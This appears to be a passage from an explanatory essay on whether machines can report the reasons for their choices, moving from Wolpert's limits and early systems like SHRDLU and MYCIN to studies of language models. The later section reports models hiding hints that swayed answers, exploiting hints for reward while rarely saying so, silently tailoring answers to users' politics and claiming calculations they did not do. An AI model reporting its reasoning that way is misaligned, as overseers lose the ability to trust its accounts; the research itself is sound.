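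According to Rummens and Cuypers, MacKay needed an implausible notion of truth to reach his conclusion. On his view, a prediction is true only if it would hold whether or not the person heard it or believed it. But "the bridge will collapse tonight" can be true even if engineers would have repaired the bridge had they heard the warning. MacKay did identify a real difficulty in giving a system a complete description of itself, because receiving the description changes the system. For example, loading a complete record of the flat-chooser's memory into that memory would change it.

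### Wolpert's inference devices

David Wolpert proved a limit that needs much weaker assumptions. In *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007), he showed that devices for observing, predicting and remembering share a mathematical structure, and he called anything with that structure an inference device. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives a simpler version. Let $u$ be a complete possible history of the universe. A device consists of two functions of $u$: $X(u)$ is how the device is set up, including the question it has to answer, and $Y(u)$ is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no.

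The device infers a quantity $\Gamma$ if, for each value $\gamma$ that $\Gamma$ can take, there is a setup $x$ that guarantees a correct answer to "Does $\Gamma$ equal $\gamma$?" That is, in every history $u$ where $X(u) = x$, the device answers yes exactly when $\Gamma(u) = \gamma$.

Now let the quantity be the device's own answer, and let the question be "Is your answer no?" A correct answer would have to satisfy

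$$Y(u) = -Y(u)$$

and neither 1 nor −1 does. So for every device there is at least one quantity that it cannot infer.

The proof holds whatever the laws of physics and the device's computing power, and it does not require the device to contain its own text. Adding an overseer that picks the best of several devices for each question would not help, because the overseer and the devices together form another device, to which the same proof applies. Including the correct answer in the input would not help either, because the device would still have to give that answer.

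But a device infers something, in Wolpert's sense, only if it is guaranteed to be right. The proof allows a device to be right almost every time, so it does not rule out training a language model to predict most of its own answers. Wolpert also points out that control theory, the mathematics of steering systems by feedback, refutes an earlier claim that a prediction about someone cannot account for how learning the prediction will affect that person.

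Wolpert also proves that no two devices can infer each other if each can be set up in any way regardless of how the other is set up. For example, suppose Bob has to say whether Alice is answering yes, while Alice has to say whether Bob is answering no. If Bob is right, their answers match, and if Alice is right, their answers differ, so they can't both be right.

### Does self-monitoring need endless monitors?

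According to the regress objection, a self-transparent machine must monitor the process by which it decides. Monitoring is also a process in the machine, so the machine would have to monitor that as well, and so on. In Armstrong's account, the series ends with a scanner that is not itself scanned. The question is whether this makes self-transparency impossible.

Self-transparency requires a machine to represent the factors that decide its actions, not all its states. The flat-chooser's contribution module runs after the machine has chosen, so it did not affect that choice, and a correct account of the choice can leave the module out. If the self-model has repaired one of the weights, however, the repair may affect later choices. To report the repair, the machine needs only a log entry recording which weight changed and when, not another monitor.

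*Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2002) describes a selective design of this kind. A deterministic mechanism finds the available actions and picks the one whose consequences seem best, and the system can introspect on the stage at which it has identified its choices. A system of this type that was choosing a flat could report that it had two flats to choose from without representing how it found them.

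Engineers could also have two monitors check each other, which would catch many faults without requiring an endless series of monitors. But Wolpert's second theorem implies that two independent monitors could not both be infallible about each other's answers.

A selective self-model has to leave out information, and some of what it leaves out may matter. Suppose the flat-chooser, with its original weights, compares B with flat C, which is identical except that it is noisier. B should win by 0.05. But the light sensor overheats while measuring B and reads 0.7 instead of 0.9. This lowers B's score by 0.06, so C wins by 0.01.

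The module now reports that C won on light, which is a correct account of the calculation because C had the higher light reading. But the two flats are equally light, and the sensor's heat was a decision factor that the self-model does not cover. Checking the predicted margin against the actual one would not expose the problem, because the module and the decision stage use the same bad reading. An engineer could add the sensor's temperature to the self-model, but a model smaller than the machine will always leave something out. Whether its reports are good enough depends on whether the omissions affect the choices people ask about.

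### Explaining a choice after making it

After taking B, the contrary flat-chooser could print, "PREDICT returned A, and I take whichever flat it does not return." This report correctly states what decided the choice, even though the machine could not have predicted that choice. The report is partial, because it does not explain why PREDICT returned A.

A machine's report on a past choice can be correct because it comes too late to affect that choice. Wolpert's first theorem applies to memory as well as prediction, so no machine could be infallible about both everything that has already happened and the answer it is now giving. But the question of why it chose option B an hour ago is not about its present answer, so the contradiction does not arise. These arguments rule out guaranteed, complete self-prediction, but not a correct report of which factors decided a past choice. A machine still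 needs the right records or self-model to produce such a report.

If people are physical systems, they have the same limits. Ismael applies the argument to people as well as robots, and *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* extends its impossibility results to human beings, alone or in groups, with any computing aids. In Takács's example, a friend tells a diner that he will order paella, and the diner orders something else to prove the friend wrong. While he is in this mood, no prediction announced to him would come true, but he may have no trouble explaining afterwards why he didn't order the paella.

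## What have engineers built so that machines can report their reasons?

Since about 1970, engineers have been building machines that explain their choices. Unlike most later systems, the first ones had goals and rules that their programmers had written out, so they could answer questions by looking up those goals and rules.

### Programs that record their goals

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT around 1970. The program took commands and questions in typed English and used a simulated hand to move toy blocks and pyramids on a simulated table. In Winograd's sample session, the user told it to stack up both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. The hand first had to take a small green pyramid off the red cube.

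Later in the session the user asked SHRDLU why it had picked up the pyramid, and it answered, "To get rid of it." The user kept asking why. SHRDLU answered that it had got rid of the pyramid to clean off the red cube, cleaned off the cube to put it on a large green cube, put it there to build the stack, and built the stack "because you asked me to".

SHRDLU could do this because it broke goals into subgoals. To grasp a block, it needed the block's top to be clear, so it set a subgoal of clearing it, which could require finding space for whatever was there. When it finished one of its larger goals, it stored an event with a start time, an end time and a reason. The reason was the name of the nearest recorded goal above it, or a special symbol if the goal came from the user. To answer "why", the program followed one link up the tree of goals. To answer "how", it listed the main subgoals.

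These answers were accurate, and they were grounded because the goals cited in them had directed the hand. SHRDLU also didn't invent reasons. When the user asked why it had dropped the biggest block, which it had never done, it replied that it couldn't explain "a non-existent event".

But the record contained SHRDLU's purposes and left out most of what made it choose one way of achieving them over another. For example, SHRDLU chose a green cube with nothing on top of it, but it would have stored the same reason whichever cube it had used. If a planned step made a later goal impossible, the planner erased that step and tried another. A block might therefore end up in one place because another place had failed, and the stored reason would not show this.

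SHRDLU also could not examine its own procedures. When the user asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it answered "I don't know", because the scene contained no example. The user then told it to stack two pyramids, and it tried and failed. The answer was already implicit in its procedures, but SHRDLU could get it only by running them.

### MYCIN and the reasons behind its rules

MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections and which antibiotics to use. It had several hundred if–then rules, which its builders wrote with medical experts. It started from a goal, such as identifying an organism, and found the rules that could achieve it. It then tried to establish whether those rules' conditions were met by using other rules or asking the doctor. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both experts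 and non-experts are more likely to accept such a program if it can explain its actions.

Suppose MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN displays its current goal, which is to determine what kind of organism is responsible. It then lists what it has already established, such as that the organism is rod-shaped, and prints the rule that needs the missing fact. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN shows the goal that requires the kind of organism, and each further WHY moves up another goal until the main one. The doctor can use HOW to trace a fact back to its source. If the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism is rod-shaped, it cites the rule that led to this conclusion or the doctor's earlier answer.

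William Clancey discovered the limits of these explanations when he used them in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* he argued that MYCIN's rules were condensed from models of disease, and that only this deeper knowledge could justify them. One example was a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. Doctors follow it because the drug can permanently stain developing teeth. MYCIN could cite the rule but couldn't give the reason for it, because it had no information about teeth.

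This made MYCIN a poor teacher, but it wasn't a failure of self-transparency, because MYCIN correctly reported its own reason when it cited the rule. People wrote the rule because tetracycline stains children's teeth, but MYCIN withheld the drug because of the rule itself. If tetracycline had stopped staining teeth, MYCIN would still have withheld it from children until somebody edited the rule.

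Another of Clancey's examples is more damaging. A rule about meningitis requires first that the patient is over 17 and then that the patient is an alcoholic. MYCIN checked conditions in order, so it never asked whether a small child was an alcoholic. It would have asked if the two conditions had been swapped. The order therefore affected what MYCIN did, but MYCIN did not represent it as a factor and could not mention it in an explanation.

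Randall Davis, who built the WHY command, dealt with part of this problem in a companion program called TEIRESIAS. It could use "meta-rules", rules about which other rules to try first. A meta-rule is a second-order representation that affects what the program does, and the program can cite it like any other rule. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) worked on the medical side of the problem with a prototype that reasoned from causal rules and adapted its explanations to the user. The causal links were the prototype's own reasons as well as the doctors', because it used them to reach its conclusions.

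Clancey later recalled labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He came to think it would have been more accurate to call them the project's representations of what three doctors knew.

### Networks that must decide through named concepts

An ordinary neural network has no rules to cite. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed the concept bottleneck model, a network that has to make its decision through concepts that people have named. It has two stages:

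$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

In one application, $x$ is an X-ray of a knee, $\hat{c}$ is a list of scores for features such as bone spurs, and $\hat{y}$ is the severity of arthritis. The second stage calculates the severity from the scores alone. If a radiologist notices that the network missed a bone spur, she can correct that score and the second stage will recalculate the severity. This is good evidence that the named scores affect the decision.

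The names can still mislead, because a score may carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose a network learns to score flats on size, light and quiet from their listings, and trains on the past choices of an owner who also likes buildings with lifts. "Lift" is not one of the concepts, but the network can predict his choices better by adding 0.1 to the quiet score whenever a listing mentions a lift. If two flats are equally large, light and quiet but only one has a lift, that flat gets 0.6 for quiet and the other gets 0.5. With a weight of 0.1 on quiet, the flat with the lift wins by 0.01. The scores suggest that it won because it was quieter, when it actually won because of the lift.

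Researchers call this leakage. Training rewards it because it makes the final answers more accurate, whereas the overheated light sensor in the earlier example corrupted a score through a fault. In 2021 Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage by having a network score handwritten digits only on whether each was a 4 and whether it was a 5. These two scores predicted better than chance whether other digits were odd or even. Engineers can reduce leakage by forcing every score to be yes or no, but the network then loses accuracy if the list of concepts lacks something important.

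The problem is harder for language models, because no manageable list of concepts covers everything needed to write a sentence. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Chung-En Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes text classifiers that decide entirely through named concepts. Its models for writing text also have a second, unnamed channel, which training discourages from carrying information about the named concepts. Steerling-8B, a larger language model that Guide Labs released in February 2026, has a layer of concepts that people can inspect.

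A user of such a model can see which concepts were active and change them. The model's later layers use the same scores as information about the X-ray or the text, so the scores are first-order representations with readable labels. If a user asks a concept-bottleneck chatbot why it gave an answer, it writes the explanation as it would any other text, and the bottleneck does not guarantee that the explanation matches the scores behind that answer.

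### Robots that model their own bodies

Roboticists have gone further in building machines that represent themselves. *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics* (Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska, 2024) reviews robots that model parts of the self. Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built one of these robots in 2006. It was star-shaped, with four legs and eight motorised joints. Its program started with a list of the robot's parts but no information about how they fitted together.

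The robot worked out its own shape by experiment. It made an arbitrary movement and recorded how its body tilted. Its program then searched for several body plans that would explain the recording, and simulated possible next movements on all of them. It picked a movement for which the plans predicted different results, because the actual result would rule some of them out. After 16 such movements, the program used the best plan to search in simulation for a way to walk, then tried that gait on the real robot.

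Bongard and colleagues then removed part of a leg. The recordings no longer fitted the old plan of the robot's body, so the program revised the plan to show one shorter leg and produced a different gait. The plan is a self-model in the full sense, because the robot used it to predict its own movements and corrected it when the predictions failed.

Later robots learned such models with neural networks. In 2022 Boyuan Chen and colleagues had cameras watch a robot arm as it moved at random, and trained a network to learn a function

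$$s(x, y, z, \theta)$$

which gives, for any set of joint angles $\theta$, whether the arm occupies the point $(x, y, z)$. The arm could use this function to plan movements around obstacles. By 2025 Yuhang Hu and colleagues needed only ordinary video from a single camera for a robot to learn how its body moved.

All these models represent the robot's body, but not how the robot decides what to do. The star-shaped robot picked its gait by searching for one that would carry it forward, but its self-model contained only its parts and joints, not the search or the goal. Prescott and colleagues place such body models within the "minimal self", which requires no ability to reflect on oneself or hold beliefs about oneself.

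The body can be a decision factor, though. The damaged robot limped because its leg was short, and it would have walked differently if the leg had been whole. Its model included the short leg, so a routine that printed this fact would have correctly answered "why are you limping?" The robot couldn't have given a similar answer about why its goal was to move forward.

### Showing people what a robot is doing

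Robert Wortham, Andreas Theodorou and Joanna Bryson showed a robot's decision process to onlookers without changing what the robot knew about itself. Their small tracked robot, R5, searched a space for people. It had six "drives" in order of priority, including Sleep, Protect Motors, Detect Human and Roam. Each had a trigger condition, and higher-priority drives could interrupt lower-priority ones. The robot's planner sent a message whenever a part of the plan started, succeeded or failed, and software on a computer lit up the matching box in a diagram.

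*Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) describes an online experiment in which 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot. The video included the diagram for 23 of them. Everyone then explained in their own words what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the person in the video was doing. A researcher marked the answers out of 6 without knowing which group each person was in. The average score was 1.86 without the diagram and 3.39 with it.

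They repeated the experiment over three days with 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol, who watched the real robot in a pen. The display was on for some periods and off for others. The averages were 1.89 and 3.52. In both experiments the difference was too large to be likely by chance (p = 0.0065 online and 0.0013 in Bristol).

The diagram clearly helped, but even people who saw it got little more than half the available marks. One participant with a technical degree thought R5 was making a 3D map and might throw something into a bucket. In the online experiment, 68% of those who did not see the diagram said they understood what the robot was trying to do, although their explanations were mostly wrong. The diagram made online viewers more likely to say the robot was thinking (65% against 36%), but they did not rate it as more intelligent. In Bristol, the diagram made no reliable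 difference to how many people thought R5 was thinking.

The display is only an indicator. R5 behaved the same when the screen was off, and its planner did not use the diagram. The labels also need interpreting. "Detect Human" lit up when the robot had moved far enough from its last confirmed detection, was near an obstacle and sensed heat that might come from a person. An animal could also trigger it, so the label described what the designers wanted the drive to find, while the actual decision factors were distances and a heat reading.

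An earlier report on the online experiment, *What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016), suggested that explanations in ordinary language might suit non-specialists better, if the robot's plan contained enough information to generate them.

### A robot that thinks aloud

In *What robots want?*, Pipitone and Chella (2021) had a humanoid robot called Pepper help a person set a table according to rules of etiquette. The robot ran on ACT-R, a software framework for modelling human thought, in which "production rules" fire when their conditions match the contents of memory or perception. Pepper talked to itself by speaking a sentence, registering it as something it had heard, and using it to retrieve the next sentence from memory.

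For example, when the person asked Pepper to put the napkin on the fork, Pepper asked itself what etiquette required and concluded that the napkin belonged on the plate. It asked the person whether he really wanted the napkin on the fork. When he said yes, a rule raised the value of obeying him, and Pepper did as he asked.

One participant took part in 60 trials, half with inner speech and half without. Two-thirds of the trials in each half included a conflict, such as a request that broke the rules of etiquette.

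| | With inner speech | Without inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 26 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Trials the participant judged transparent | 28 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Average time to start the action | 59 seconds | 4 seconds |

Switching off inner speech also removed the rules that let Pepper ask the participant what he wanted, so the extra successes may have come from asking questions rather than from inner speech. The transparency score recorded only the participant's own judgement of whether he could follow the decision. In one trial without inner speech, he asked for a fork that was already on the table. Pepper stopped and correctly explained why it couldn't pick up the fork, but the trial still counted as not transparent.

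Whether the speech is faithful depends on the sentence. "The position contravenes the etiquette!" states a mismatch that Pepper had detected, and hearing the sentence leads to the next step, so the speech is part of the decision process, unlike R5's diagram. But *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism* gives a similar dialogue in which Bill insists on having his knife on the wrong side of the plate, and the robot remarks, "I don't want to disappoint him", which is also a sentence recalled from memory. Bill's "yes" determines what the robot does, and nothing in the dialogue suggests that the robot represents his disappointment. A listener can't tell which sentences describe a cause and which the designers added to sound natural. Pipitone and Chella acknowledge that the software designer fixed all of the robot's knowledge in advance.

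### Agents that track their own attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has proposed that the brain uses a simplified model of its own attention, which he calls an attention schema, to help control that attention. In 2021 Andrew Wilterson and Graziano tested whether such a model would help an artificial agent. The agent, a neural network that learned by trial and error, had to catch a falling ball. It could see clearly only inside a small "spotlight" that it could move, with visual noise everywhere else. In one condition it also had an attention schema, a set of extra inputs that showed where its spotlight was.

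The agent learned to follow and catch the ball when it had the schema, but learned poorly without it, even though its other inputs contained enough information to solve the task. When Wilterson and Graziano disabled the schema in a trained agent, the agent's performance dropped sharply.

The agent therefore relied on its schema, whereas R5 did not use its diagram. Unlike a body model, the schema also represents part of how the agent processes information. What the agent sees depends on where its spotlight is, so the spotlight's position is one of the agent's decision factors.

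This self-model is very limited, though. The experimenters supplied it and kept it correct, so the agent did not have to discover where it was attending. The model showed where the spotlight was but not why the agent had moved it there, and the agent could not report anything. In 2024 Kathryn Farrell, Kirsten Ziman and Graziano found that networks with an attention schema developed patterns of attention that other networks could classify more easily. A machine that models its own attention may therefore become easier for others to interpret, even if it never describes itself.

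### How close do these systems come to a self-model?

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe a draft standard for autonomous systems that sets levels of transparency for a robot's users. Level 1 is a user manual, and level 2 is an interactive version of it. Level 3 requires the robot to answer "why did you just do that?", and level 4 "what would you do if…?" A separate level for accident investigators requires the robot to log the reasons for its high-level decisions.

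A log like SHRDLU's would be enough to answer many level 3 questions, but not those about options the program had rejected. Level 4 questions are harder because a log contains only what happened. To answer them, a machine needs to run its decision process, or a good model of it, on an imagined case. The star-shaped robot could do part of this. If an engineer deleted a leg from its body model, the program could work out how the robot would walk without that leg.

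The levels concern what a robot can tell people, so a robot could meet them without using its explanations for anything else. A robot's place on the scale from indicator to self-model also depends on whether it uses its explanations in other ways.

| System | What it represents about itself | What it uses this for | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| R5's display | Which parts of its plan are active | Nothing | Indicator |
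| Concept bottleneck | Nothing, since its concepts describe the input | Not applicable | Readable first-order representation |
| SHRDLU | Past goals and their purposes | Answering questions and interpreting references to past events | Log with reasons |
| MYCIN | Rules it used and goals they served | Answering WHY and HOW | Log with reasons |
| Pepper with inner speech | Some steps and conflicts in its current task | Choosing its next step and informing its partner | Partial self-model with scripted reports |
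| Attention-schema agent | Where its attention is | Moving its attention | Minimal self-model without reports |
| Star-shaped robot | The shape of its body | Planning and recovering from damage | Self-model of the body |

The systems that explain their actions best make little use of those explanations when they act. If somebody altered a stored reason in SHRDLU's memory, its answer to "why?" would be wrong, but its hand would move blocks as before. The star-shaped robot and the attention-schema agent depend on their representations of themselves but cannot report them. Pepper, to some extent, both uses its reasons and reports them. If an engineer removed the stored sentence about etiquette, the step it triggers would not follow, and Pepper might never ask the person what he wanted. MYCIN with meta-rules would also rank above plain MYCIN, because it could both act on a rule about its own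 rules and cite it.

An engineer could combine these abilities in a small program, as the self-correcting flat-chooser does on paper. But in most of these systems, people chose the terms of the explanation in advance. Winograd named SHRDLU's goals, doctors helped to write MYCIN's rules, and Pepper's designers supplied its sentences. The star-shaped robot did discover the length of a leg without being told, but it could test that by moving. To discover its own reasons in the same way, a machine would have to experiment on its decisions, for instance by changing one input at a time and checking whether its choice changed.

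## Do language models correctly report what decided their answers?

SHRDLU and MYCIN answered "why?" by looking up goals and rules that their programmers had written. A language model has no such record to look up, so its explanation of an answer may be correct, confabulated or a mix of the two.

A model might not mention a factor in its decision that it could have named if asked. Similarly, a man who chose a flat because his ex-wife lives nearby may not mention her until a friend asks. So researchers have tested separately whether models volunteer the factors that influenced them and whether they can state those factors when asked.

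### Do models volunteer what moved them?

Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question about chemistry. An experimenter asks the question again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, and the model switches to B. The professor's opinion was very likely a decision factor. The chain of thought is faithful in this respect if it cites that opinion as a reason, but not if it gives only chemical arguments for B.

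Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought contained no mention of them.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. They used six kinds of hint and counted only the cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so length does not indicate completeness. Rewarding the models for correct final answers raised the rates modestly before the gains levelled off. When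 such training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He asked each model 498 questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer, and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. A language model used as a judge classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

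These rates are much higher than those of 2025, but they are weak evidence that newer models are more likely to acknowledge hints, because the rate for DeepSeek-R1, which was in both studies, also rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the company may have updated the model.

He also scored the same cases a second way. A program searched each chain of thought for telltale phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and counted any match as an acknowledgement. A panel of three language models then judged the chains without a match.

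| What the hint contained | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the grading program expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

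The professor's opinion shows how much the results depend on the scoring. The search accepted any mention of him, whereas the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on what he thought. A model that mentions his opinion, says it is working out the answer independently and then agrees with him would pass the search but probably fail with the judge. The judge's standard is better for assessing self-transparency, because such a model has reported an input correctly but misreported how much it affected the answer.

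According to the judge, models acknowledged the stolen answer most often, and their own earlier answers and the professor least often. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful hints less than 2% of the time. A system that reported whatever influenced its answers would not show such differences. Either models detect some influences better than others, or training has made them more likely to mention some than others.

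A weakness of the design is that Young ran each question only once without a hint and once with each hint. A model that was already close to switching answers might have switched because of some incidental effect of the extra text, in which case it would be correct not to give the professor's hint as the reason.

People who use these models often read only the final answer, which mentions hints even less often than the chain of thought does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the chain of thought mentioned the hint and the final answer did not, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. In Young's experiment, the chains of thought of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint 93% of the time, and its final answers never did. Young thinks this kind of gap suggests that models systematically suppress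 acknowledgement of the hint. But he instructed the models to select exactly one answer, and a brief reply may omit the hint simply because it omits most of the reasoning.

### Influences that arrive indirectly

A hint inside a question is easy to notice, but a model that works as an agent also reads emails, notes and web pages, any of which may affect what it does. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on such influences in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model can tell from the user's documents whether the user is liberal or conservative.

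Gema and colleagues put information about the user's politics either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. The information either summarized the user's views plainly or was raw material from which the model had to infer them. The researchers then checked whether the model took the user's side and whether its chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the user's politics. They kept only cases in which the same model had taken no firm position without the information.

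All 15 models stated the decision less often when the information came through a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference. The difference between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models probably noticed the cues, because when Gema and colleagues asked 11 of them directly which side the material pointed to, each was right more than 80% of the time.

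A low rate of disclosure matters more if the model often follows the user's preference. Gema and colleagues therefore calculate how often a model follows it silently:

$$\text{silent following} = \text{following} \times (1 - \text{disclosure})$$

If a model follows the preference in half of all cases and says so in 40% of those, it follows it without saying so in 30% of all cases (0.5 × 0.6). Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between user messages and tool results. A second judge found a higher disclosure rate for every model but the same main pattern, so the comparisons are more trustworthy than the exact rates.

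*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares the reasoning models gave when they answered the same item in opposite ways under different conditions. If the reasoning explained the answer, it should change when the answer does. On average, the two texts were 96% as similar as texts that led to the same answer. The change in reasoning was statistically significant only for GPT-4o, and not for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Overall similarity is a crude measure, because one changed sentence can reverse a conclusion. Still, the result is consistent with much of the explanation staying the same whichever answer the model gives.

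Developers do not guarantee that the chain of thought is accurate either. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that it is sometimes misleading even when it is very convincing.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

An explanation that leaves out the hint is incomplete. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether the steps it does describe took place. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024.

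Researchers built a more readable substitute for part of a language model, made up of millions of "features". Many of these respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The researchers traced which features influenced which others as the model produced an answer, then checked the result by suppressing or replacing features in the original model.

When Claude added 36 and 59, it used two routes in parallel:

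- A rough route combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrived at a sum near 92.
- A precise route combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 and arrived at a sum ending in 5.

Claude answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got this, Claude said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude reached 95 in this conversation and found the same two routes.

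Claude's explanation is partly right, since Claude did combine the 6 and the 9. But the traced routes do not include carrying a 1 and adding up the tens. Nobody could tell this from the answer alone, because both methods give 95, just as adding up weighted scores and "take the best" can both lead to flat A.

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learns to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusts its parameters until it gets sums right, by whatever method works. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, in which people describe their own method. If this is correct, the explanation is not grounded, and a model that added by some third method would presumably also describe carrying the 1.

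The precise route does appear to affect Claude's output. The same feature was active when Claude completed a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where the year should have been 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the predicted year became 1998. However, their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures only part of the computation. The addition case shows that a fluent and correct-looking explanation can be wrong, but not how often this happens.

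Anthropic also describes a case in which Claude's explanation was accurate. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, its chain of thought included finding the square root of 64, and the researchers found features for that step. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. If the prompt included a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and chose intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

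### Can models name a factor when asked?

The simplest question to ask a model about its answer is which word decided it. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) had two older models label short texts as positive or negative and then name the most important word. They then blanked out that word, ran the text again, and counted the explanation as faithful if the label changed.

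On 1,000 texts, the label changed for only 12% of the smaller model's explanations and 13% of the larger model's. These rates are low partly because many labels do not depend on any single word. Doi and colleagues also blanked each word in turn to find the one with the most influence. Removing that word changed the label in 34% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, so both models did less than half as well as they could have.

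*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) asks language models to name the attribute, rather than the word, that decided each of their choices on themes such as drugs, policy and software. It fits a statistical model to those choices and compares the attribute that best explains each one with the attribute the language model names. In the quarter of choices with the narrowest margins, the two differed 42% of the time.

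Some of these disagreements may not be the language model's mistakes. When two attributes contribute almost equally, a small error in the fitted weights can change which one appears to contribute more. But the disagreement also persisted in a minority of cases where one attribute was clearly ahead, which a small error in the weights would not explain.

One can also ask a model whether a suggestion influenced its answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trains models to answer such questions and measures how much their statements add to what an outsider could work out. Scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfectly distinguishing influenced from uninfluenced answers. A classifier given only the question and the suggested answer scored 0.78, and adding the model's statement raised this to 0.87. A classifier also given whether the suggestion was correct scored 0.91, and adding the statement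 raised this by only 0.03. The statements were therefore informative, but an outsider could work out much of what they conveyed without them. The paper accordingly claims "accurate self-attribution, not introspection".

### Describing a tendency

A model may be better at describing how it generally behaves than at explaining a single answer. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a particular behaviour, such as choosing risky options, without describing the behaviour in words. They then asked the models about it in a fresh context window. When asked to describe its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries, a model trained to take risks answered "Risk-seeking". Models trained to write insecure code could also describe that tendency.

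The models could not have taken the answer from their recent choices, which were not in the context window, or from the fine-tuning examples, which did not state it. Later work confirmed that the models' self-descriptions change with their behaviour. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) extends the finding to models that fine-tuning had made broadly harmful. Their self-descriptions shifted again after further training to correct them.

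A very small change to a model can produce this effect. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a rank-1 adapter, the simplest adjustment that a common method of fine-tuning can make, is enough. Even a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations, could reproduce the behavioural effect. The representations involved were specific to one domain, so they do not give the model a general ability to describe itself.

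Researchers disagree about what these reports show. Lindsey holds that Betley's result requires privileged access, and cites an experiment in which Wang and colleagues made a model risk-seeking using only a steering vector, and the model still described this tendency. Plunkett and colleagues are more cautious, because the fine-tuning may also have taught the model to call itself a risk-taker. The steering-vector result does not settle the disagreement, because a vector that pushes a model towards risky choices might also push it towards the word "risk".

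"Risk-seeking" is also a very coarse report, because if the only alternatives are risk-seeking and risk-averse, a guess will be right half the time. Plunkett and colleagues wanted to know whether models could report something more precise.

### Reporting five weights for each of 100 characters

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices for each of 100 characters, including Macbeth. They then had each model make 50 new choices for each character, each in a separate context window, to find out which weights it had actually learned.

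Nobody can read these weights off the network, so Plunkett and colleagues estimated them by logistic regression. For each attribute $i$, let $d_i$ be option A's lead over option B, as a fraction of that attribute's whole range. The method assumes that the probability of choosing A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 d_1 + \beta_2 d_2 + \dots + \beta_5 d_5)}}$$

and finds the five values of $\beta$ that best fit the choices. Suppose $\beta$ is 4 for ceiling height, and two condos differ only in that A's ceiling is higher by half the range. The sum is 2, so the model should choose A about 88% of the time. If $\beta$ were −4, it would choose A only 12% of the time. A model that keeps choosing low ceilings will therefore get a negative weight for height, even if it never mentions ceilings.

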